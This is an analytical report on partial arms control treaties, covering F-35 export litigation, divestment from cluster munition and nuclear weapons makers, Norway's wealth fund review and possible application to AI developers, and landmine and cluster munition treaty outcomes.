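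### Aircraft parts for Israel

Britain and the Netherlands both supply parts for the F-35, a combat aircraft that Israel has used over Gaza. Eight partner countries produce and maintain it, and their parts go into a shared pool of spares that also serves customers such as Israel. The Court of Appeal's *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025) records that in September 2024 Britain suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, because the foreign secretary had found a "clear risk" of serious violations of the laws of war. But Britain exempted parts for the shared pool, after the defence secretary advised that suspending them would disrupt the whole F-35 programme and undermine American confidence in Britain and NATO.

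Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption. No UN embargo applied to Israel, so on the first question Al-Haq argued that the exports would violate Britain's duty under the Geneva Conventions to ensure that others respect them. On the second, it pointed to the risk of genocide and war crimes. This was harder to argue because Article 6 requires knowledge, and showing a risk may not be enough.

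The British government maintained that the exemption was consistent with its international obligations. It weighed the danger to civilians in Gaza against the security of NATO, an approach that resembled the American reading of "overriding". On the Swiss reading, NATO's needs would not have counted. Britain's own licensing criteria are stricter than either reading. They rule out an export whenever there is a clear risk of a serious violation, and ministers had to depart from them to let exports of the parts continue.

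Britain's High Court held in June 2025 that it could not rule on the treaty arguments, because Parliament had not made the treaty part of domestic law and defence and foreign relations were matters for ministers. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that November. The legal group GLAN stressed in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the judges had not found the exemption compatible with the laws of war.

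Dutch campaigners did better, mainly because a Dutch decree on military exports refers to the country's international obligations. In February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague found a clear risk of serious violations and ordered the exports to stop. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) ruled in October 2025 that the judges should not have assessed that risk themselves, and gave the minister six weeks to reassess it using the criteria in the treaty and in EU rules.

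The case also exposed a gap in the treaty. Article 7 only encourages governments to reassess a licence if they learn something new after granting it, and the Dutch licence dated from 2016. The Supreme Court agreed that the minister had no duty to reopen the licence, but held that once he did, he had to apply the proper test.

The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a letter to parliament, says the new assessment took account of current circumstances. The government kept the ban even though a ceasefire had begun in Gaza in October. PAX, one of the groups that sued, says in *Crucial victory* that no Dutch F-35 parts have gone directly to Israel since February 2024. That covers only direct shipments, and parts sent to other countries could still enter the shared pool.

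An earlier British case, over Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen, shows how little a victory in court may change. According to the claimant, Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), the Court of Appeal found in June 2019 that ministers had acted unlawfully by licensing arms without assessing whether Saudi forces had already violated the laws of war. The government then made the assessment, called any violations "isolated incidents" and resumed licensing in July 2020. The High Court dismissed a second challenge in June 2023, according to the UK government's *Notices to exporters 2023/10* (2023). The litigation took seven years and led to a better procedure and a pause of about a year in new licences.

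### Who joined and what they reported

By August 2026 the treaty had 118 members. They include 33 of the world's 50 largest arms exporters (Solmirano 2026, *Status of Participation*), but those 33 account for less than half of the trade. The United States alone accounted for 42 per cent of world arms exports in 2021–25, according to SIPRI data reported by the news site Particle.news.

The United States signed the treaty in September 2013, reversing the Bush administration's opposition (Alley 2014, *Firing Blanks*). A majority of senators opposed it, and in April 2019 President Trump announced that he was withdrawing the signature. The Heritage Foundation (2023), a conservative think tank that also opposes the treaty, quotes his complaint that it gave a platform to people who wanted to constrain American arms sales to allies. In July 2019 the United States notified the UN that it did not intend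 to join, which ended its duties as a signatory.

Members must report their arms exports and imports every year, though they may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) gives figures for how many members report.

| Year covered | Reports in by the next conference | Reports in by August 2026 | Share of reports kept private |
|---|---|---|---|
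| 2015 | 72% | 87% | 8% |
| 2018 | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| 2020 | 54% | 75% | 35% |
| 2022 | 58% | 73% | 33% |
| 2024 | 64% | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 61% | 61% | 30% |

The fall from 87 to 61 per cent exaggerates the decline in reporting, because late reports for recent years are still coming in. The share of reports submitted by the next conference has recovered somewhat since 2020. The drop in the share of reports made public is more serious. About eight in ten of the reports due for 2015 are now public, compared with about four in ten of those due for 2025.

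It is much less clear whether the treaty has changed who gets weapons. *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, by Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, examined how members had put Articles 6 and 7 into national law and practice, but not which transfers they had approved. The Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty at 10* credited the treaty with prompting many countries to adopt or reform export laws, but found no clearly observable progress in reducing human suffering and very little work on measuring the treaty's effects.

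The Arms Trade Treaty does not aim to shrink the arms trade, so the 9.2 per cent rise in world arms transfers between 2016–20 and 2021–25 is little evidence of whether it works. The arms that SIPRI found still reaching Libya and Yemen in 2025 despite UN embargoes are also weak evidence, unless treaty members supplied them. A proper test would compare similar sales by members and non-members before and after 2014. Even that would be difficult, because governments already careful about their customers had the least reason to stay out of the treaty.

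### What regulation gained

The landmine treaty has 44 more members than the Arms Trade Treaty, although people often assume that a regulation will attract more members than a ban. Regulation did bring in certain exporters that the bans had not. China and South Korea belong to the Arms Trade Treaty and to none of the three weapons bans. Britain, France and Germany also belong, but they had already accepted the landmine and cluster munitions bans.

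The concessions to the United States look like a poor bargain in hindsight, since they stayed in the treaty after the United States withdrew its signature. They probably weren't needed to win over the European exporters, which already followed the EU's "clear risk" rule, but they may have made it easier for China to join.

The larger drawback is that members judge their own exports. When Ukraine laid antipersonnel mines, other governments could identify a breach from the mines alone. To show that Britain's F-35 exemption was a breach, a critic has to establish what Israel did, what British ministers knew and what "overriding" means, and the treaty provides no body to settle these questions. The Stimson Center concludes that members have no meaningful way of holding one another to account. A government can therefore join the treaty and take some credit for acting responsibly while selling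 arms much as before.

This discretion also makes it hard to tell bias from judgement. The International Human Rights Clinic notes that some European states have been more tolerant of arms transfers to Ukraine than to other places, which some people in the global South see as hypocritical. They may sometimes be right, but the treaty requires governments to judge each case separately, so a government that arms a country under invasion and refuses another buyer may be applying the treaty correctly.

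Campaigners could not have won a ban on the arms trade, because most governments import weapons for their own defence and the UN Charter recognises their right to defend themselves. They might have won a stricter Article 6, for example one that prohibited transfers when there was a serious risk that the weapons would be used in crimes, not only when the exporting state knew they would be. Campaigners could then have pointed to clearer breaches without challenging the trade as a whole, but China might not have joined the treaty.

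### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A treaty on AI adopted in May 2024 went through much the same bargaining. The 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, negotiated it with the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. It requires countries that join to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it leaves nearly all uses of AI lawful, unlike the prohibitions that some middle powers are now considering.

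*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty in which the United States and the European Commission set most of the agenda. American officials wanted the treaty to cover only government uses of AI because they had no domestic law on which to base promises about companies. Under the compromise, each member can either apply the treaty's rules to companies directly or address the risks by other measures. The treaty exempts national security uses altogether. *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI governance* (Javadi) adds that the negotiators excluded campaign groups from the drafting at Washington's request.

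Campaign groups had pressed for explicit bans on unacceptable uses, but the final text only requires members to assess whether they need a ban or moratorium on certain uses. European governments could accept weak terms because the EU's AI Act would bind EU members to stricter ones, much as the EU's export rules had already gone further than the Arms Trade Treaty. Javadi would prefer a comprehensive UN treaty with fewer members, who could try to recruit other countries later.

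The United States signed the convention on the day it opened, 5 September 2024, as did Britain, the European Union and seven other states. The convention needed five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The exemptions remain in the text whether or not the United States ratifies it.

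## Cutting off finance to producers

A treaty gives its members no authority over a weapons maker in a country that has not joined. But many weapons makers sell shares, borrow money and look for customers abroad, including in member states. Since the 2000s, campaigners have used those connections to pressure companies whose own governments would have left them alone.

A member state can ban its banks and funds from financing producers. A large investor can publish a list of companies it refuses to own, which smaller investors may copy. Hundreds of them now use Norway's list as a guide, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*. Banks can also adopt policies against lending to producers, even when no law requires it. A customer can refuse to buy anything from a company that makes the weapon, but governments are often reluctant to do this. Norway, for example,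 buys fighter jets from Lockheed Martin even though its wealth fund is barred from owning the company's shares.

### Does a ban on assistance cover investment?

In 2007 Belgium became the first country to outlaw financing the makers of cluster munitions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions did not yet exist, so the law was based on Belgium's own 2006 ban on the weapons. The financing law exempted funds that track a stock market index.

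The convention's ban on assistance does not mention money. In *How International Law Regulates the Financing of Cluster Munitions*, the lawyer Jan-Phillip Graf argues that financing a producer is illegal assistance, citing state practice and national laws. The argument is easy to accept for a loan that pays for a bomblet factory, but harder to apply to buying a producer's shares on the stock exchange, because the money goes to the previous owner of the shares.

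British ministers said in 2009 that the ban covered direct but not indirect financing of the weapons. Switzerland's 2012 law treats buying a producer's shares or bonds as indirect financing, which it forbids only when it is used to get around the ban on direct financing. Campaigners reply that money is interchangeable, so a loan for a company's civilian work frees other funds for its weapons.

*Countries' best practices* (2018), by the campaign Stop Explosive Investments, listed 11 countries with laws against investing in producers of cluster munitions and 35 others that interpret the ban on assistance in the Convention on Cluster Munitions as covering such investment. By the convention's own count, 12 members had such laws by April 2026. Many governments have evidently found it easier to state an interpretation than to pass a law, but a statement alone gives banks no rule to follow. Stop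 Explosive Investments (2019) recommended laws that cover all producers and all types of investment, with monitoring and enforcement.

### Cost of capital and reputation

Divestment could hurt a company by raising its cost of capital, which is the return that investors and lenders demand for their money. Suppose investors with a tenth of the market's money refuse to hold a company's shares. The other investors must then hold about 11 per cent more each. They will want a slightly lower price for putting more of their money into one company, so the company will have to give up more ownership to raise the same amount.

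Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen modelled divestment with realistic numbers in *The Impact of Impact Investing* and found its effect too small to change what companies do. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan (1999) studied the campaign against apartheid and found little visible effect on the share prices of companies with business in South Africa. But Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in *The Price of Sin* (2009) that alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares, which many institutions avoid, earned higher returns than comparable shares. This suggests a large and lasting boycott can keep a share price down.

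Loans may matter more than shareholdings, since they bring a company new money and banks are harder to replace than shareholders. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that coal companies whose banks had adopted strict policies against coal borrowed less and were more likely to close plants.

Divestment can also damage a company's reputation with customers, staff and legislators. Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury compared the fossil fuel campaign with earlier ones in *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013). They expected the direct financial effects to be small and thought stigma was the greater threat. Their evidence came largely from the earlier campaigns, where the effect of divestment is difficult to separate from everything else that was turning people against an industry.

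An investor that wants its sale to affect a company's reputation has to explain publicly why it sold. In October 2009, PAX and the Belgian group FairFin began publicizing such decisions with a list of financial institutions that had stopped investing in cluster munitions producers and those that still did. They updated the list almost every year, according to PAX's *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions* (2018).

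### Why companies stopped making cluster munitions

Singapore Technologies Engineering is the clearest case of investor pressure. Singapore has never joined the convention, but in 2015 the company announced that it would no longer make cluster munitions or antipersonnel mines. ICBL-CMC reports that the company's president, Tan Pheng Hock, told PAX this was partly because "we often get asked by the investment community" about cluster munitions. However, Singapore had suspended exports of the weapons in 2008, so the company had already lost its foreign market and probably gave up little by ending production.

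Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster munitions in 2016 and gave falling orders as its main reason. The United States had last budgeted money for new ones in 2007, so Textron depended on foreign buyers. It said the political climate had made it hard to get official approval for those sales. Earlier in 2016, after reports of civilian casualties in Yemen, the Obama administration held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia. Lost orders explain Textron's exit better than divestment does, although the campaign against the weapon had probably helped make the sales controversial. Textron's decision also left another American company, Orbital ATK, with no use for a rocket motor it made only for Textron's weapon.

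In late 2018, the listed Israeli company Elbit Systems bought the state-owned manufacturer IMI. Foreign investors could put pressure on Elbit by selling its shares, which they had never been able to do with IMI. HSBC sold its Elbit shares at about that time. Elbit said publicly that it did not make cluster bombs, and in 2020 it confirmed to PAX that it had ended production of IMI's M999 shell and everything else the convention bans.

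The US Army still chose the M999 design to replace older shells, renaming it the XM1208. It releases nine submunitions, just inside the convention's limit, but ICBL-CMC warn that the American replacements may still fall under the ban. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026).

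In South Korea, the Hanwha conglomerate moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company in 2020. The defence ministry confirmed in 2025 that a contractor had made cluster munitions in 2024. A company that leaves the business can improve its reputation while another company takes over the work.

ICBL-CMC also found evidence of new production in Iran, Myanmar and North Korea, where campaigners have hardly any shareholders to lobby. On this record, investors can influence a listed company that sells other products and faces weak demand for its cluster munitions, but they have not been able to stop a government that still wants the weapons from finding a supplier.

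### The money behind nuclear weapons

Makers of nuclear weapons have a much more dependable customer. *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026), the latest edition of PAX and ICAN's Don't Bank on the Bomb survey, puts Honeywell's outstanding nuclear contracts at $75 billion or more and General Dynamics' at $28 billion. A company with contracts of that size could probably withstand the loss of some shareholders.

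The campaign had nevertheless appeared to be making progress. *Rejecting Risk*, PAX and ICAN's 2022 study, counted 101 financial institutions with policies against investing in nuclear weapons. According to Muñoz's *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*, the number of institutions with significant investments in producers fell by a quarter, to 260, after the nuclear ban treaty took effect in 2021, but the 2026 survey found 301 such institutions.

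| Finance for nuclear weapons producers, by year of analysis ($ billion) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 454 | 471 | 508 | 697 |
| Bonds held | 7 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Loans | 180 | 222 | 205 | 208 |
| Underwriting (help in selling new shares and bonds) | 105 | 55 | 65 | 92 |

These totals overstate the money going to nuclear weapons because they cover each company's whole business, including Boeing's and Airbus's airliners. The $189 billion rise in shareholdings also reflects higher defence share prices, so it does not measure new money. Loans grew by only about $2 billion. The increase in the number of investors is therefore better evidence that attitudes have changed, although the survey counts only large holdings and its list of companies has changed slightly.

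Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, three American firms that mostly run index funds, own almost two-fifths of all the shares and bonds in the survey. An index fund buys whatever is in its index, so its managers don't separately decide to invest in a weapons maker, and campaigners have no such decision to ask them to reverse.

Only three of the 301 institutions, all South African, come from a country that has joined the nuclear ban. Banks in member states may have withdrawn their investments, but the survey counts only shareholdings of at least 0.5 per cent, and most of these banks were probably too small to own that much of Lockheed Martin. Either way, the treaty's members now have very little investment left to withdraw. Most of the money is in countries that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's.

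### European investors return to defence

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many European investors reconsidered whether avoiding arms makers was ethical. The Swedish bank SEB reopened some of its funds to defence companies that spring. In 2025 the German asset manager Allianz Global Investors dropped a rule against investing in companies that make nuclear weapons for states allowed to have them under the NPT. Muñoz and Snyder report that governments and arms producers have pressed investors to support the industry, and that many institutions have kept their nuclear policies while some have changed them.

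The most important change may come in Norway, whose oil fund is worth more than €2 trillion (Euronews, *Norway may open €2 trillion wealth fund to nuclear weapons makers*, 2026). The ethical guidelines it has followed since 2004 barred it from investing in 14 companies that make components of nuclear weapons and are together worth about $1 trillion (Reuters, *Norway wealth fund may invest in top defence firms after 21-year ban*).

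On 4 November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions from the fund and ordered a review. The fund's Council on Ethics kept assessing companies but stopped publishing its assessments of those it found at risk of breaking the guidelines, according to its own account, *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. Ending publication removed most of the threat to a company's reputation.

The review committee reported on 15 October 2026. It proposed that the fund normally try to influence a company before excluding it, and that it continue to publish its exclusions and the reasons for them. It also proposed letting the fund invest in nuclear weapons producers based in allied countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Those countries are the United States, Britain and France.

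Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a "paradox" that the country relied on NATO's nuclear deterrent but could not invest in the companies behind it. Kirsti Bergstø, who leads the Socialist Left party, had answered this argument in parliament a year earlier, saying that buying equipment Norway needs was very different from investing in nuclear weapons. Her distinction is reasonable, since a country may have few suppliers of fighter jets but can choose among thousands of shares. Stoltenberg's argument is stronger as an objection to relying on nuclear protection while condemning those who provide it.

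Parliament is due to vote in June 2027. The Progress Party supports the change, but the Greens and the Socialist Left oppose it, and the Labour government needs both parties to pass its budget, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026).

The committee's exception does not extend to cluster munitions, which Norway has promised by treaty never to make. In 2025 the European Commission similarly proposed that its rules for certain sustainable investments should exclude only makers of weapons banned by treaties that most EU members have joined. Those weapons include cluster munitions, antipersonnel mines, and biological and chemical weapons, but not nuclear weapons. A ban seems to protect an exclusion over the long term only where the investor's own government has accepted the ban.

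### Could divestment reach AI developers?

Norway's fund is one of the world's most influential ethical investors, and the review of its rules was already partly about AI companies. In October 2025 Stoltenberg said that the Council on Ethics was investigating several technology companies over human rights and war, and that a UN rapporteur had named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in a report on the occupied Palestinian territories. He argued that a fund that could not own the world's largest companies "can hardly remain a global index fund". Parliament suspended exclusions 12 days later, and IPE reported that one reason was the risk of having to sell some of the fund's largest technology holdings. Norway also wanted to avoid more trouble with Washington, which had objected when the fund sold its shares in the equipment maker Caterpillar.

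The size of these companies is a serious obstacle. An index-tracking fund can leave out a small weapons company without much effect on its returns. But the Norwegian fund's six biggest shareholdings in mid-2025 were all large technology companies, which together made up about a tenth of its value. That autumn, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, was worth more than four times as much as all 14 barred defence companies combined. A law with an exemption like Belgium's would not apply to index funds.

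Some leading AI developers depend on new outside money far more than arms makers do. In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion and OpenAI announced investments of $110 billion. Unlike selling existing shares, refusing to take part in such a round withholds money from the company itself.

Few of these investors are likely to refuse, however. OpenAI's $110 billion came from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank, which all have commercial reasons to invest. GIC, a sovereign wealth fund owned by Singapore, was one of the two lead investors in Anthropic's round. A coalition that included countries with such funds could withhold significant capital, but Singapore has not joined the cluster munitions convention and abstained on the nuclear ban.

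Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can also pay for much of their AI work with income from their other businesses, though they borrow too. In February 2026 Alphabet raised more than $30 billion from bonds, including a 100-year bond whose buyers were evidently not worried about the company's access to money. Lending policies might still affect smaller firms that build data centres on credit.

Investors would also need to know what to exclude. In 2020 an earlier Norwegian committee proposed adding lethal autonomous weapons to the fund's list, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Norway's Ethical Recommendations*. PAX called the idea groundbreaking and noted that other investors had copied the fund's weapons rules before. The Norwegian government's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* do not list autonomous weapons. They do cover weapons that "violate fundamental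 humanitarian principles" in normal use, so the fund could arguably exclude autonomous weapons anyway. No comparable rule exists for AI in general. Until someone defines a forbidden kind of AI, a bank cannot check whether a company is developing it, as it can with cluster bombs. Belgium's example suggests that a single country could write the first definition without waiting for a treaty.

How hard companies resist would depend on how much of their business the definition covers. Singapore Technologies Engineering gave up one product among many. A developer told to stop building more capable models would lose what its investors are paying for, and would probably accept almost any increase in its cost of capital rather than stop. A narrower AI red line (a specific use or development that an agreement would prohibit) might be easier to enforce. For example, companies could stop supplying software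 for weapons that attack people and keep most of their business.

Reputation may matter more than capital for these companies, because they compete for a small number of researchers who can easily find other jobs. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

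## What treaties without the great powers have achieved

Four outcomes, measured separately, help show what a partial treaty has achieved: whether members complied, whether holdouts changed their conduct, whether fewer people came to harm, and whether the rule survived when members felt threatened. The landmine treaty has the longest record on all four.

Most of the evidence about mines comes from Landmine Monitor, the yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) states that it is "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime". Its researchers gather public information and stay out of war zones. They also want the treaty to succeed, although they have published plenty of bad news about it.

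### Stockpiles and minefields

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, about four times what the United States held in 1997. Global Rift, drawing on the 2026 survey, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks. Governments count their own mines, so nobody can rule out hidden stockpiles.

Two members, Greece and Ukraine, are openly in breach of the treaty. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) records that their deadlines for destroying stockpiled mines passed years ago. Greece began sending mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the work paused in 2025. Another 62 members keep some mines for training and research, as the treaty allows. Bangladesh keeps more than 12,000, which seems a lot for that purpose.

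Few member governments are known to have used mines. Yemen acknowledged a violation by its forces in 2011, and Ukraine has used mines against Russia. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, also a member, of laying mines along their disputed border. Cambodia denied it. According to ABC News, the 2026 survey found evidence of new use there but could not establish who was responsible.

Clearing land has been much slower than destroying stocks. Thirty-two members have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia in March 2026, three decades after its war. Global Rift puts the number of contaminated states at 99 in 1999 and 57 by 2024, although the 57 include three areas that are not states. MAG's figure from the 2026 survey is at least 65, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed contamination. The number has clearly fallen since 1999, but how far depends on what is counted.

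The treaty's ten-year limit for clearance has become easy to extend. By late 2025, 32 members still had clearance deadlines to meet, and 26 of them had been working for 20 years or more. Only five members had finished since 2014.

Members released 1,115 square kilometres of suspect land in 2024, 80 per cent of it through non-technical survey. Survey teams check records and question residents to find out whether land that people avoid is really mined. This lets farmers return to safe fields, but it removes no mines. Physical clearance worldwide fell by 26 per cent that year to 175 square kilometres, mainly because Cambodia cleared less, according to MAG's *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2025). It fell again in 2025, to 163 square kilometres, though teams still destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

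### Reading the casualty count

Landmine Monitor's casualty series starts in 1999, the year the treaty entered into force. The figures here cover selected years and are rounded where later editions revised the total.

| Year | Deaths and injuries recorded |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About 9,200 |
| 2013 | About 3,400 |
| 2016 | About 9,400 |
| 2020 | 7,073 |
| 2021 | 5,544 |
| 2022 | 4,710 |
| 2023 | 5,757 |
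| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Besides antipersonnel mines, the count includes anti-vehicle mines and explosives left over from fighting, such as unexploded shells and bomblets. In 2024 improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540. The other 42 per cent of casualties involved unidentified devices or other types of device, many of them outside the treaty. The treaty covers improvised mines that a person sets off, but the armed groups that lay most of these mines cannot join the treaty.

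Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines, a closer measure of harm from the weapon that governments promised to give up, tripled between 2020 and 2024 to their highest level since 2011.

A change in recorded casualties may reflect a change in reporting rather than in the danger. In June 2026 Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) recorded 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025. More reports had raised the figure to 1,891 by November. Ukraine had only 293 recorded casualties in 2024 despite its vast minefields. Armies seldom publish their losses from mines, so the count probably misses most soldiers killed or injured by them. Leaving them out would inflate the recorded civilian share, which was 84 per cent in 2025.

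Researchers covered fewer countries in the early years, so casualties probably fell by more between 1999 and 2013 than the table shows. Better information also accounts for part of the rise after 2014. Campaigners in the 1990s often quoted 26,000 casualties a year, but that was an estimate, so the apparent fall of almost three-quarters to the 6,929 recorded for 2025 is not a reliable measure of the decline.

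Even allowing for these problems, the series does not show a steady decline. According to Common Dreams, the survey had recorded 165,724 casualties by the end of 2024. That is an average of about 6,400 a year, and the figure for 2025 was higher.

Half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, both outside the treaty. In Myanmar the army and its opponents both lay mines, and recorded casualties rose from 545 in 2022 to 2,029 in 2024, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar records world's highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies*. Syria's total rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, after its civil war had largely ended. Norwegian People's Aid's *New Data Shows Thousands of Civilians Killed and Injured by Landmines* reports that about 1.3 million Syrians came home from abroad that year, many of them to contaminated land. Casualties can therefore rise when people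 return to old minefields, even if nobody is laying new mines.

### Mines outside the treaty

In 1997 Stephen Goose defined success as only five countries still producing antipersonnel mines and none exporting them. By late 2025 the survey listed 12 non-members that produced mines or had not ruled it out, but only four (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be actively producing or developing mines. There were also signs of production in Ukraine, a member. The world had come close to Goose's target for production.

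Open trade in antipersonnel mines almost disappeared in the 1990s. But in November and December 2024, the United States announced two transfers of the mines to Ukraine, and Iran has recently advertised mines for export.

American policy has changed with almost every president.

| President | Policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | Signed a temporary ban on exports in 1992, which Congress later extended |
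| Clinton | Refused the treaty in 1997 but set a goal of joining by 2006 if alternatives were ready |
| George W. Bush | Dropped that goal in 2004, promised to give up long-lasting mines after 2010 and kept self-destructing ones |
| Obama | Ended production in 2014 and limited use to the defence of South Korea |
| Trump, first term | Allowed self-destructing mines anywhere from 2020 |
| Biden | Restored the Korean limit in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024 |
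| Trump, second term | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to the geographic limits in December 2025, as The Washington Post reported |

American forces' conduct changed much less than the policy did. They have hardly used antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and the 2026 survey does not list them among that year's users. This could be a sign of stigma, but American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan also had little reason to lay minefields, because they were usually patrolling or attacking rather than holding a fixed line.

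Other holdouts have used mines when they felt threatened. India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border during the crisis of 2001–02. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has increased its use. The 2025 survey also cites reports that Iran laid mines along its borders with Afghanistan and Pakistan, and North Korea along its borders with South Korea and China.

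In 2021 the survey confirmed new use of mines by only one government, Myanmar's. The 2026 edition names Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. If the treaty restrained governments that had not joined it, it did so most when few of them were fighting wars in which mines are useful.

### Cluster munitions

Members of the cluster munitions convention have an even better record. Nobody has reported or alleged new use by a member since states adopted the treaty in 2008, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the German summary of this year's survey. Someone used cluster munitions in Mali, a member, in May 2026, but the researchers could not confirm who was responsible.

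All 42 members that declared stockpiles have destroyed them, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. If armies had fired a tenth of these munitions and a tenth of the submunitions had failed (close to the M85's failure rate in Lebanon), they would have left about 1.8 million duds, compared with perhaps a million in Lebanon in 2006. Some of the stock was old and might never have been fired, but destroying the stockpiles still removed a real danger.

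Eleven members have finished clearing their land and another eleven still have land to clear. None finished in 2025, although members released 15 per cent more land than in 2024.

States outside the convention have behaved much worse. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions during the period covered by the 2026 survey. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a plan to move almost 50,000 more from Turkey to Ukraine through private companies, one of them Bulgarian. Bulgaria belongs to the convention, so the company's involvement could put the Bulgarian government in breach of the bans on transfer and assistance.

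American diplomats have also become more openly hostile to the convention. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting it. Russia cast the only other vote against the resolution, while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that are not members of the convention.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at nearly 240 per cent. Unlike the landmine count, this one includes people hit during attacks. Mines Action Canada (2026) reported that attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar caused 946 of the casualties and that duds caused the other 117. Nearly nine-tenths of the recorded casualties came from new attacks in two countries that had never accepted the ban.

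### How much did the treaties cause?

The political scientist Adam Bower makes the main scholarly case that the landmine treaty influenced states outside it. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), he argues that a treaty can change what governments expect of one another even if the strongest states oppose it. The treaty sets a clear standard, and a large membership makes that standard look normal. Members defend it at regular meetings and criticise departures from it. A state that stays outside the treaty still has to justify its conduct, and may adjust some of it to avoid standing out.

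American behaviour up to 2024 fits this account fairly well. The United States stayed out of the treaty, stopped exporting mines, hardly used them and paid for more mine clearance than any other country. But it had banned exports five years before the treaty existed, and it was already funding clearance abroad. The campaign may have encouraged both American restraint and the treaty, in which case stigma could have restrained the United States without the treaty adding much, at least in the early years.

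Statistical research offers little support for Bower's argument. In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco compared the conduct of countries that had and had not joined the main treaties on the laws of war in interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that members deliberately killed fewer civilians. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues pooled 224 studies of treaties on many subjects. They found that treaties on trade and finance generally worked, but those in other fields mostly did not, and that enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to make treaties more effective. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties have very little enforcement.

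Neither study isolates the effect of the landmine ban, and doing so would be difficult. The casualty series includes no years before the treaty. Most governments joined within a few years of one another, leaving few similar countries to compare them with. Those that joined may also have been the least likely to use mines anyway.

Fewer wars and more money for clearance could explain much of the apparent success. Casualties fell as long wars ended in countries such as Angola and Sri Lanka. They then nearly tripled between 2013 and 2016, during heavy fighting in Libya, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen, although no member had left the treaty. War explains the yearly casualty total better than treaty membership does.

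Money clearly matters for clearance. Governments and other donors spent $1.07 billion on mine clearance, help for victims and related work in 2024. The largest donor was the United States, which has not joined the landmine treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports that the American aid freeze of February 2025 disrupted clearance of cluster munitions, notably in Southeast Asia, and that later cuts reduced capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan. The landmine treaty probably helps attract money by setting deadlines and giving affected members a right to seek help. Almost 93 per cent of the land cleared of mines in 2024 was in member states, but governments that want to clear their land also have more reason to join.

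Some armies would have scrapped old mines eventually, but it is unlikely that so many would have destroyed their whole stock, including usable mines, without a legal duty and a deadline. Neither peace nor clearance money explains the destroyed stockpiles. A country at peace can leave its mines in a warehouse for decades, as several holdouts have done.

### What clearing Mozambique was worth

Casualty figures omit the harm that landmines do by keeping people off roads and fields. *Landmines and Spatial Development*, by Giorgio Chiovelli, Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou, studies this harm in Mozambique, which was heavily mined when its civil war ended in 1992 and declared itself free of known minefields in 2015. The paper uses thousands of clearance reports to compare places cleared at different times, with the brightness of their lights in night-time satellite images as a measure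 of economic activity.

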